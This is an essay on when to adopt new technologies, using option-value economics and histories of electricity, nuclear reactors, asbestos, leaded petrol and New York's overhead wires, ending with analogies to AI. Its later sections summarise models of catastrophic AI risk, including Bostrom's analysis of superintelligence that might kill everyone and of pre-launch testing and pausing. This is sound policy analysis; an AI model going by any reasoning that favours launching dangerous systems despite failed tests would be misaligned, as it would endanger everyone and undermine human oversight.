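If people undervalue the technologies that last, they also wait too long to use them. Suppose the benefit of a technology rises steadily from zero to 10 percent of a country's yearly income over 40 years. The total is two years' income. A country that starts five years late and follows the same path collects about 1.53 years' income by the end of those 40 years, so the delay costs it nearly half a year's income. The loss is large because the late country misses the last five years of the path, when the benefit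 is close to 10 percent, rather than the first five, when it is close to zero.

But latecomers often advance faster, as Japanese workshops did when they went straight from hand looms to electric ones. If the late country also reaches 10 percent in year 40, it loses only a quarter of a year's income. The calculation also assumes that the technology succeeds. If only one in ten such technologies succeeds, the expected loss from a five-year delay is about 4.7 percent of a year's income. Adopting all ten early is then worthwhile only if each costs less than that.

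A second argument for acting early holds even if nobody underrated the technology. People find many of the uses of a technology only by using it, so waiting until the uses are clear may mean waiting for ever. The first power stations sold current for lamps, and their dynamos stood nearly idle during the day, so their owners looked for daytime customers and found them in workshops and tramways. *The Electric Grid*, from the NYC Municipal Archives, describes how New York's elevated railways later replaced their steam engines with electric trains, and how exhibitions of household appliances built up a further market. A company with idle dynamos had a much stronger motive to think of these uses than a gas company did.

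This argument shows that somebody has to go first, but others can often use the lessons. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue in the cabin. Boeing's engineers could read the findings before they finished the 707, which outsold the Comet many times over. Early use of jets benefited aviation, but de Havilland, which made the Comet, bore much of the cost. This supports government funding for early trials more than it supports any one firm volunteering to go first.

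Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it matters less. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did lead in several of those industries, but American firms used computers more widely, which Ding attributes partly to American universities training more software engineers.

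His other cases are Britain in the first Industrial Revolution and the United States in the decades before 1914. Germany was then ahead in chemicals, but American engineering schools and common standards, such as uniform screw threads, helped machine tools and interchangeable parts spread from one industry to the next. Electricity plays a smaller role in this account than readers might expect, because American factories made their big gains from it in the 1920s, after the United States had overtaken Britain.

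Three cases are few, and a country that is growing fast for other reasons can afford more engineering schools. Still, Ding's mechanism answers the objection that a country can let others go first and copy them. Published findings cross borders easily, but a mill owner who wants to rearrange a factory needs engineers nearby who know how. Training them early is also fairly safe, since mechanical engineers can move to another industry if their first one does poorly. Ding's argument therefore supports investing early in skills much more strongly than buying machines early.

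### Early commitment to the wrong version

Buying early often means choosing a design before anyone can compare it with the alternatives, and experience with that design then makes it hard to abandon. Suppose the first power station of type A costs 100, and the cost falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles. The first station of type B costs 110, but its cost would fall by 20 percent with each doubling. After eight stations of type A, the next one costs about 73, against 110 for the first of type B, so every buyer sensibly chooses A. If those eight stations had been type B, the next type B station would have cost about 56.

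The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that something like this happened with atomic power, a technology its promoters had overrated. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water because they were compact enough for submarines. The government wanted a civilian power station quickly, so it based one on the naval design. That station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Manufacturers had years of experience with water-cooled reactors before other types were ready to compete, and most of the world's reactors are now cooled by ordinary water. Cowan doubted that this was the best design.

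Britain's experience makes this doubt hard to settle. Britain preferred gas-cooled reactors, and in 1965 it committed to an advanced version before building a full-sized one. The first station ordered, Dungeness B, did not produce power until 1983. Gas cooling may have been a poor choice, or it may have been a good choice that Britain carried out badly. In both countries, early commitment certainly removed the chance to find out at low cost whether the chosen design was a good one.

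Early electricity supply left similar problems behind. According to Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), London had 70 generating stations at the end of the First World War, using 10 frequencies and 24 voltages. A motor bought in one district might not work in the next, and linking the stations meant converting equipment that customers already owned. New York's utility kept supplying direct current, the kind Edison had sold from Pearl Street, to a few old buildings until 2007.

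Firms that go first do badly more often than their reputation suggests. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used reports from the time to identify the first firms in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had often asked surviving companies whether they were pioneers, which left out those that had failed. Golder and Tellis found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, and that the firms leading each market in its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Most of their categories were consumer goods such as soap and cameras, so the figures may not carry over to power stations, although British investors in the electric companies of 1882 also saw many early firms fail.

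### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for early safeguards begins with a problem that David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, described in 1980. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He added that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why people learn about a technology's effects late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after firms have turned it into products, sold them in large numbers and fitted them into everyday life. That growth also makes the technology harder to control. A town with ten electricity poles can move its wires in an afternoon, but by the time it has ten thousand, thousands of customers depend on them and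 the companies that own them have money for lawyers.

Strict rules at the start, which the dilemma is often taken to support, can easily be the wrong ones because they are written in ignorance. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) recommended decisions that people can reverse, whose mistakes they can spot quickly, and that leave other choices open. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He blamed large scale and long lead times, among other things, for making mature technologies inflexible.

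Lead times matter because they affect how much people build before they discover a problem. If a country orders five power stations a year, each takes ten years to build, and faults take five more years to appear, it will have ordered 75 before it learns about the first fault. If each station takes two years to build and faults appear a year later, it will have ordered 15. On this view, a safeguard can be a limit on size, or a rule that a second design must stay in use, and nobody has to identify the harm in advance. Such safeguards would also have protected the early adopters of nuclear power from their own choice.

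### A century of warnings about asbestos

The best-known collection of evidence for early safeguards is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Most of its cases are hazards that somebody noticed long before anyone acted. Asbestos has the longest record.

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes what happened next. In 1906 the doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in an asbestos factory for fourteen years. The patient had said that the nine others in his room all died at about thirty, but nobody checked this. Murray added that factories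 were now taking more care over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. That year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos mills. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Britain did not survey its asbestos workers until 1930. Of those with twenty years or more in the job, 66 percent had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Dust rules followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest, which can result from a few months' exposure and take forty years to appear.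 Britain and the EU adopted bans in 1998 and 1999. The first rules came 33 years after Deane's warning, and the British ban took effect 101 years after it.

The cancers fit Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody could have known about them while the industry was small. The lung disease does not, because Deane described it when large-scale mining was 19 years old, and policymakers ignored her reports. Leaded petrol is an even clearer case of an early warning being ignored. A chemist warned American health officials about the lead additive in October 1922, and petrol containing it went on sale the following February. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how the additive became publicly controversial in 1924, after refinery workers died, and how scientific and legal challenges took another fifty years to have any influence. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

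The slow onset of asbestos diseases also made it easier to keep putting off action. Because the diseases take ten to forty years to develop, each new set of deaths resulted from dust exposure a generation earlier, and companies could always reply that conditions had improved since. Murray had said so in 1906, and others were still saying it decades later. Gee and Greenberg call the gap between exposure and disease the "latency lacuna". Their strongest point for early safeguards is that controlling dust to prevent the lung disease would also have reduced the cancers, which nobody had yet foreseen.

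A study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of the 52,600 asbestos victims expected between 1969 and 2030 if it had banned the material in 1965, once most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, rather than in 1993. The study took the expected total from the Dutch government. But asbestos also protected buildings from fire and made better brakes. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, considered a complete ban ludicrous because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. However, some American refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s.

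Asbestos was cheap partly because its makers did not pay for the illness it caused, and cartels helped to keep substitutes off the market. The European Environment Agency recommends in its *Conclusions* that there be several ways to meet a need, so that no single technology becomes a monopoly as asbestos did. Cowan's work on reactors suggests the same precaution for a different reason.

### New York's overhead wires

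Electricity's safety record is mixed. Arc lamps, which lit New York's main streets from 1880, ran at dangerous voltages. Each lamp needed about 50 volts, and the lamps were wired in series, so a circuit of 40 needed about 2,000. By 1886 the city had more than 1,500 arc lamps, according to the City University of New York. Their badly insulated wires hung from poles among telegraph and telephone wires.

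By 1887 the city had rules requiring companies to put their wires underground. The companies went to court, and Brush Electric, which had built the first arc circuits, threatened to leave. A blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles across the city, but the wires stayed overhead. On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed a lineman named Charles Erdmann. Three days later John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, died on the wires near City Hall, and his body hung there for more than an hour above a crowd of thousands. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the arc lights off, leaving what *The New York Times* called "endless tunnels of gloom". The History News Network dates the blackout to 14 October.

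More lawsuits followed, but the courts eventually stopped protecting the poles. In December, crews began clearing the wires, and New Yorkers celebrated the new year largely by gaslight and candles. Over the next few years the poles came down. The shutdown delayed electricity only briefly, and the elevated railways and shops went on to use far more of it.

It is harder to say how dangerous the wires had been, because most of the people counting deaths had a commercial interest in the answer. Harold Brown, an engineer who campaigned against alternating current, told Edison in November 1889 that it had killed 40 people, 11 of them in the past three months. Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current through underground mains and competed mainly with alternating current. Elihu Thomson, whose company sold arc lighting and alternating current, had pointed out in 1888 that vehicles had killed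 about 25 people in New York's streets since the start of that year. Today in Science History quotes his complaint that the press gave those deaths a line of small type but displayed a death by electric wire prominently. He was probably right about the relative risk, but the wires could be buried, and the companies had already had two years to do it.

The worst proposal of the period came from New York's Health Department. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* reports with approval that the department wanted to limit alternating current to 260 volts, when street mains carried it at about 1,000. Lines at lower voltage need more copper, so the limit would have required about 15 times as much to deliver the same power with the same loss. Large stations could not have afforded to supply distant customers, yet large alternating-current stations that did so later gave American factories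 cheap power. The limit never took effect. It would have been an early and well-meant safeguard, but a very expensive one, and Edison's company would have gained from it.

Fire insurers did better with electrical wiring. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued wiring standards in 1881, the year before Pearl Street opened, and British electrical engineers published theirs in 1882. Insurers charged lower premiums for buildings that met the standards, and from the 1890s Underwriters Laboratories tested switches, sockets and wire and listed the ones it approved. The first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. Insurers paid for the fires, so they learned about the harm early and wanted to prevent it, whereas asbestos makers left most of the cost of the disease to workers, their families and health services. Insurers could also correct a bad rule in the next edition, as the code's editors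 still do every few years. Making rules that can be corrected in this way is close to what Collingridge later recommended.

### False alarms and delayed benefits

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, studied the opposite mistake in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). His cases include coffee, printing, margarine, tractors, refrigeration and recorded music. He argued that people usually oppose a new thing because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and seldom merely because it is new. They often present this as a worry about safety. Edison's campaign against alternating current is one of his examples.

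American dairy farmers attacked margarine as unhealthy and fraudulent, and Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950. Later research found that the hardened fats in many margarines raise the risk of heart disease, but the dairy industry had not known this and its tax did nothing about it. Juma's most recent case is a salmon engineered to grow faster. Its developer went to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the mid-1990s, and the agency approved the fish in November 2015. Cambridge Network reports that critics of precaution call it an instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death.

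Juma chose cases of resistance that looked mistaken in hindsight, and the first volume of *Late Lessons* was similarly limited to warnings that proved right. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume to help fill this gap, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

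The count does not support PreventionWeb's conclusion, in its summary of the volume, that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". The 88 were examples chosen by critics, not a sample of all warnings, so the count shows that critics often chose badly, but not how often warnings prove false. Nobody seems to have a good base rate for that. The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that regulators rightly resisted. The false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but it does not count because no government withdrew the vaccine.

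The four false alarms were saccharin warnings, extra maize planting against a blight that did not return, the swine flu vaccination of 1976, and American reluctance to allow food irradiation. By figures from the time, the swine flu programme had a budget of $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, a pandemic risk of about 3.5 percent would have justified the programme. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have been easier to reverse than injecting 40 million people. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreak.

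Irradiation, which kills germs in food with radiation, is the best example among the four of a benefit that caution postponed. An international expert committee had judged it safe by 1981, but the FDA did not approve it for red meat until 1997. Some people must have fallen ill from meat that irradiation would have made safe. But even after 1997, few shops sold irradiated beef because many customers did not want it, so the regulator's sixteen-year delay probably did less harm than one would expect from its length.

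## Does the history support waiting?

Waiting can be the better choice even when people expect a technology to do more good than harm, if they will know more later and could not undo a mistake made now. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value."

The idea came from disputes about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on but nobody could restore. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that someone who ignores the chance of learning more about the land's value will be too quick to build, even if they don't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974, and called it the irreversibility effect. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied this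 kind of reasoning to firms deciding when to invest.

### A worked example

Suppose a project costs 100. With a probability of 0.4 it will prove worth 300, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. Acting now is worth

0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20,

so a firm that had to decide today would go ahead. Now suppose that in a year everyone will know which kind of project it is. A firm that waits will build only if the news is good. If it discounts next year's money by 10 percent, waiting is worth

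0.4 × (300 − 100) / 1.1 = 73.

Waiting is worth 53 to the firm. The 60 percent chance of avoiding spending 100 on a worthless project is worth 55, and getting the expected profit of 20 a year late loses about 2. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's option value is the 55, the value of the information, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the 53, which includes the loss from delay. Fisher claimed that the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2003) showed that they differ by that loss.

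Increasing the value of a good project does little to change the answer. If a good project were worth 600, acting now would be worth 140 and waiting 182. Acting now is better only if a good project is worth more than 1,750 or the chance of success is above about 85 percent. So even if people underrate new technologies, that is a weak reason not to wait a year to find out whether a project is good. The stronger reasons for acting now concern what happens during the wait.

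### What a delay costs

The example assumes that a good project will still be worth 300 next year. If waiting cuts that value below about 155, acting now is better. Inventors often face losses that large. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed the telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of a similar device. Bell would probably have lost nearly everything by waiting a year.

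Buyers rarely lose so much by waiting. A household that kept its gas lamps until 1913 went without some comfort, but could then buy a bulb several times as efficient as the first ones on sale. Waiting can also be worthwhile when there is nothing to learn. If the project's cost falls from 100 to 80 over the year, waiting is still worth 36. Rosenberg describes how telephone engineers found ways to send 24 or more conversations down a pair of wires that had carried one. Such improvements often led telephone companies to delay buying the next generation of equipment. Optical fibre improved just as quickly, and the standard cable of the early 1990s carried more than twelve times as much information per second as the one AT&T tested in the mid-1970s.

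The length of the wait matters too. If the truth takes 15 years to come out instead of one, waiting is worth only 19, slightly less than acting now. If it takes forty years, which is how long electric motors took to raise factory productivity, waiting is worth less than 2. But a factory owner did not need national statistics to judge electric drive. An owner who considered it in 1895 could read Professor Crocker's summary of other manufacturers' results six years later, and at six years waiting is worth 45. (Owners who kept their steam plants even after that often had a different reason, which was that they had already paid for them.)

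### Learning with time and learning by use

The example assumes that the truth will become known whatever the decision-maker does. Fisher and Hanemann state this assumption openly in their model, where information comes with the passage of time or from a separate research programme.

If instead nobody learns anything until someone tries the project, waiting a year is worth only 18, the original 20 received a year late. If a trial costs 15 and reveals the truth within a year, it is the best choice, worth 73 − 15 = 58, far more than waiting or building at full scale.

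History has examples of firms learning by using a technology and of firms learning from advances made elsewhere. Laser telephone links depended on clearer glass, and carbon lamps on a better vacuum pump. Neither advance came from using more lasers or lamps. In such cases a firm can wait and watch for the advance.

Factory electrification was different. Rosenberg writes that learning how best to arrange a factory around electric power took decades of experiment, which only people with electric factories could carry out. He describes a similar pattern in medicine. Doctors had detailed CAT and MRI images of the inside of the body before they knew how to read them as signs of disease, and learning to read them reliably often took years of further research. When he wrote in 1996, doctors were still struggling to interpret PET scans, which measure how organs are working. If no hospital had bought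 a scanner, hospitals would have learned very little by waiting.

Learning by use creates a problem when many firms can see the results. A firm that runs the trial gets 58, while a firm that watches gets 73. Each would like another to go first, but if they all hold back, each gets 18. A grant of 15 to one of them solves this, as long as the results are public.

A trial may also give the wrong answer. Suppose it always shows when a project is bad but makes half of the good ones look bad too. It is then worth only 21, barely more than going ahead without a trial. Trials of new systems are especially prone to this error, because a small part of a new system can look like a poor version of the old one. For example, a factory owner who used electric motors to drive the old shafts could reasonably have concluded that electricity offered little. For some systems, the smallest reliable trial is a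 large fraction of the whole project.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

So far a failed project has cost only the 100 spent on it. If failure also does lasting harm of 50, acting now is worth

0.4 × 300 − 100 − 0.6 × 50 = −10,

while waiting for the truth is still worth 73, because nobody builds the bad project. If the harm falls on other people, the firm still sees a gain of 20 and goes ahead.

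At the other extreme, a firm might be able to sell a failed project after a year and get its money back. It would need to recover about 97 of the 100 for acting now to do as well as waiting. Few investments are that easy to reverse, though training engineers comes closer than building power stations. New York could bury its overhead wires at a moderate price, but London's mix of frequencies and voltages was more expensive to correct, and the lung damage from asbestos was permanent.

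Asbestos also shows that waiting and trials can both fail badly. Waiting alone would not have revealed that it causes cancer, and a ten-year trial would have been too short to detect mesothelioma.

Option value can favour acting early. Fisher and Hanemann discuss a lake where nutrients from sewage feed the growth of algae. If a town waits to treat its sewage and the trout die out, another fish may take their place, and the trout may never return even after the water recovers. A town that starts treatment early can stop if it later learns that the lake was never in danger. The chance of learning more is therefore a reason to treat the sewage early, although the money spent on a treatment plant is also hard to recover.

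By the same reasoning, an asbestos factory in 1900 should have installed fans to remove the dust, since it could have switched them off if the dust had proved harmless. The Collingridge dilemma is less severe for such safeguards, because people can impose them before knowing whether they are needed and drop them later. So someone who takes option value seriously may want to delay a technology but hurry its safeguards, rather than wait on both.

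### Small steps and many paths

Rosenberg, who thought that no one could assign useful probabilities to the uses of an early laser, reached a similar view without the arithmetic. Although he said it was not his job to recommend policies, he thought that committing early to one large, specific project was likely to be wasteful and that a series of limited decisions was better. His evidence came from American weapons procurement, the space programme, research on an artificial heart, and synthetic fuels.

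He criticized the "single-mindedness" of the American government's large investment in nuclear power after the Second World War, which led it to neglect other energy sources and ways to use energy more efficiently. He did not object to the investment itself, even though it ran into trouble. He wanted governments to hold a "deliberately diversified research portfolio" and to let private firms explore what it turned up.

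The example can also show the value of trying more than one design. If two rival designs each have a 0.4 chance of success, each trial costs 15, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent. Trying both is then worth 86, compared with 58 for trying one. If the designs share a weakness, so that they succeed or fail together, trying both is worth only 43. Variety therefore adds value when the designs would fail for different reasons. A country that ordered water-cooled reactors from three manufacturers would have had little of that kind of variety.

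Rosenberg thought that markets supply this variety because people who disagree about the future can each back their own hunch. Firms also drop failing research quickly, and he doubted that governments would. The United States then had more than 700 federal laboratories, which spent over $23 billion a year, more than half of it on weapons and other defence work. But a market gives firms no reason to stop when the harm falls on someone else, and the asbestos makers carried on for most of a century.

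His list of wasteful projects has the same weakness as his list of underrated inventions, because he chose the cases and did not count the large early commitments that paid off. Some investments also have to be large. Britain's national grid was a single commitment to one system and seems to have paid off, but it came when electricity supply was more than forty years old and its value was no longer in doubt. The grid therefore supports building on a large scale late more than it supports doing so early.

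In a recent paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing lines of research when people are unsure which will do harm. He finds that there can be a reason to put more resources into the harmful line, contrary to the usual case for variety. He also finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That remedy would have been of limited use against asbestos, because its harm was so slow to appear.

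### How slowly to adopt a risky technology

Two recent papers, both written with AI in mind, apply this kind of reasoning to general-purpose technologies that might cause a disaster. They reach very different conclusions about how long to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. Their main example rests on these assumptions:

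- The two technologies are equally good at the start. The old one improves by 2 percent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent.
- There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average.
- After a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage worth between one and five times what it produces, and half of those sectors can't switch back.
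- People learn only from the passing of time, because each year without a disaster makes them more confident that there will not be one.

The table applies their formula to these numbers to show the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

| Years from the start | Chance that it is dangerous | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
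| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts slightly earlier but takes much longer to reach every sector, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. A short delay also matters less when future output is so large. At a discount rate of 4 percent, all the future output of a technology growing at 2.6 percent is worth about 71 times the first year's output, and at 3.8 percent growth it is worth 500 times. Losing the first year's output therefore matters little compared with an irreversible disaster, which would damage all the output that follows.

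That result reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than what the sector produces. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Much of the delay also comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users gain nothing. If it were already 50 percent better, then under the formula, 12 percent of sectors would adopt it at once in the slower-growth case. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse, and that trying the technology in a few sectors might make sense if people learn from using it.

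Electricity mostly caused damage that was small compared with its benefits. Electrocutions and fires killed people, but the light and power were worth far more than the harm, and cities could make the system safer without giving it up. Asbestos caused irreversible damage, but it doesn't fit the assumption that years without visible harm are good evidence of safety. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so twenty years without cases would have been almost no evidence that asbestos did not cause it.

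In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors, since the most profitable use may be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until people know more, while letting other sectors use it.

### When waiting is also deadly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the opposite concern, that people die during a delay. He considers AI far more capable than any human, which might kill everyone or might bring cures for disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it.

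He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

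That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies before it happens. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results.

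| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast research favour a short wait, because slow research gains little from more time and fast research finishes early. By this way of counting, the best plan in the second row of the table is to launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would roughly offset that benefit.

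A 3 percent discount rate, which gives less weight to the distant future, lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by nine-tenths without superintelligence, the formula without discounting would give a wait of 32 years, because people would be less likely to die while waiting.

The assumption that matters most is whose lives count. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, though in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays can then be best if they reduce the risk. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. His reading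 fits the simple model better than it fits Bostrom's advice, which is to move quickly until the technology exists and then be ready to pause before using it widely.

He advises a late pause because he thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can examine the actual system, which is learning by use on the scale of a trial. In the more detailed version of his model, the best pause at that stage often lasts from a few months to a few years. He warns that pausing too early might achieve little and make people less willing to pause again, or might move the work to less careful countries.

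In another version, researchers don't know at the start how dangerous the system is, and they test it repeatedly. The best plan is then to let the results determine the launch date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He adds that the value of the tests depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision, which British officials failed to do with the early reports on asbestos dust.

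## How well do the analogies with electricity and lighting fit artificial intelligence?

People often use the history of electricity to predict how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will spread and how large its effects will be. The decision to hurry or delay AI depends partly on these predictions. Some conclude that AI's effects will be large but slow, and others that its benefits will far outweigh its harms. Critics reply that the comparison leaves out what is new about AI, above all its ability to help build better AI.

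### The case for a slow transformation

The best-known forecast of slow change from AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the title does not mean that AI will matter little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

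Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. A laboratory develops a better model, firms turn it into products, people start using the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Laboratories control the pace of the first stage, but the other three depend on how fast people, firms and regulators change. Narayanan and Kapoor take the electric factory as a precedent. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

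In their guide, they warned that disappointment with GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, was a poor reason to agree with them. Their thesis concerns what happens after a model exists, so a model's quality neither confirms nor refutes it, and the rapid gains in AI's abilities since then do not count against it. Whole industries reorganising within a few years would be evidence against it.

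Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, sees the same pattern in daily life. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) describes a social process in which a few early users show others what is possible and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. Vinsel told an audience of historians that he has no doubt AI is useful to them, but he called its adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even".

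The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a similar view from growth theory in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They regard growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, compared with about 2 percent now, and growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

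Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, while 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten. Moll and Imas think that growth above 10 percent would need all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy;
- people keep spending on the things AI can make, rather than on things it can't;
- somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value;
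- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) asks who will buy the output if machines replace workers on a large scale. Investment would then take a larger share of output and consumers a smaller one, so the market that rewards further innovation may shrink. By contrast, wages were rising fast in the 1920s, when factories were using electricity.

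### Lamplighters and weavers

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used lighting to make a different point in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). He wrote that many of today's jobs would have looked trivial to people a few centuries ago, but "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". He is probably right, but the people looking back never had the job, so their attitude is no evidence about whether the lamplighters found other work at similar pay.

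In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, Schlott (2026) argues more broadly that history is a helpful guide to AI and shows technology making lives better. Technology as a whole has made lives better over two centuries, but that is a weaker basis for predicting the effects of any one technology, because the same period included asbestos and leaded petrol.

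Others draw a warning from the Industrial Revolution. In July 2026 a group of economists and AI experts published an open letter called "We Must Act Now", which had close to 200 signatures on its first morning. *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* (Wright, 2026) reports that they want society to remember that the period also brought new problems. The two readings are compatible, since hand-loom weavers were ruined and wages later rose.

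### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

An article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, calls the comparison with electricity a "category error" because infrastructure that produces energy differs from infrastructure that uses it. It argues that artificial lighting is a better comparison, since cheap light let cities and factories work at night and led to films and lasers. It argues that the best comparison is the chemical industry, which combined basic elements into new products for every sector, much as AI combines data.

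The objection to the electricity analogy is weak, because whether a technology produces energy has no obvious bearing on how widely it spreads or how long it takes to pay off. The article's investment figures are more useful. Around 1920, American spending on power stations and grids was three times as large a share of the economy as AI spending was when the article appeared, and spending on the chemical industry reached a similar share. So the AI boom was not unusually large by historical standards, though investors can lose money in a boom of any size.

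*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention. Those like the light bulb raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. If such an invention raised output per hour by 10 percent over ten years, growth would be about one percentage point a year higher for that decade and then return to its old rate. General-purpose technologies like the dynamo keep prompting further inventions, and inventions like the microscope make research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues think that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they expect it to take a long time to spread through the economy.

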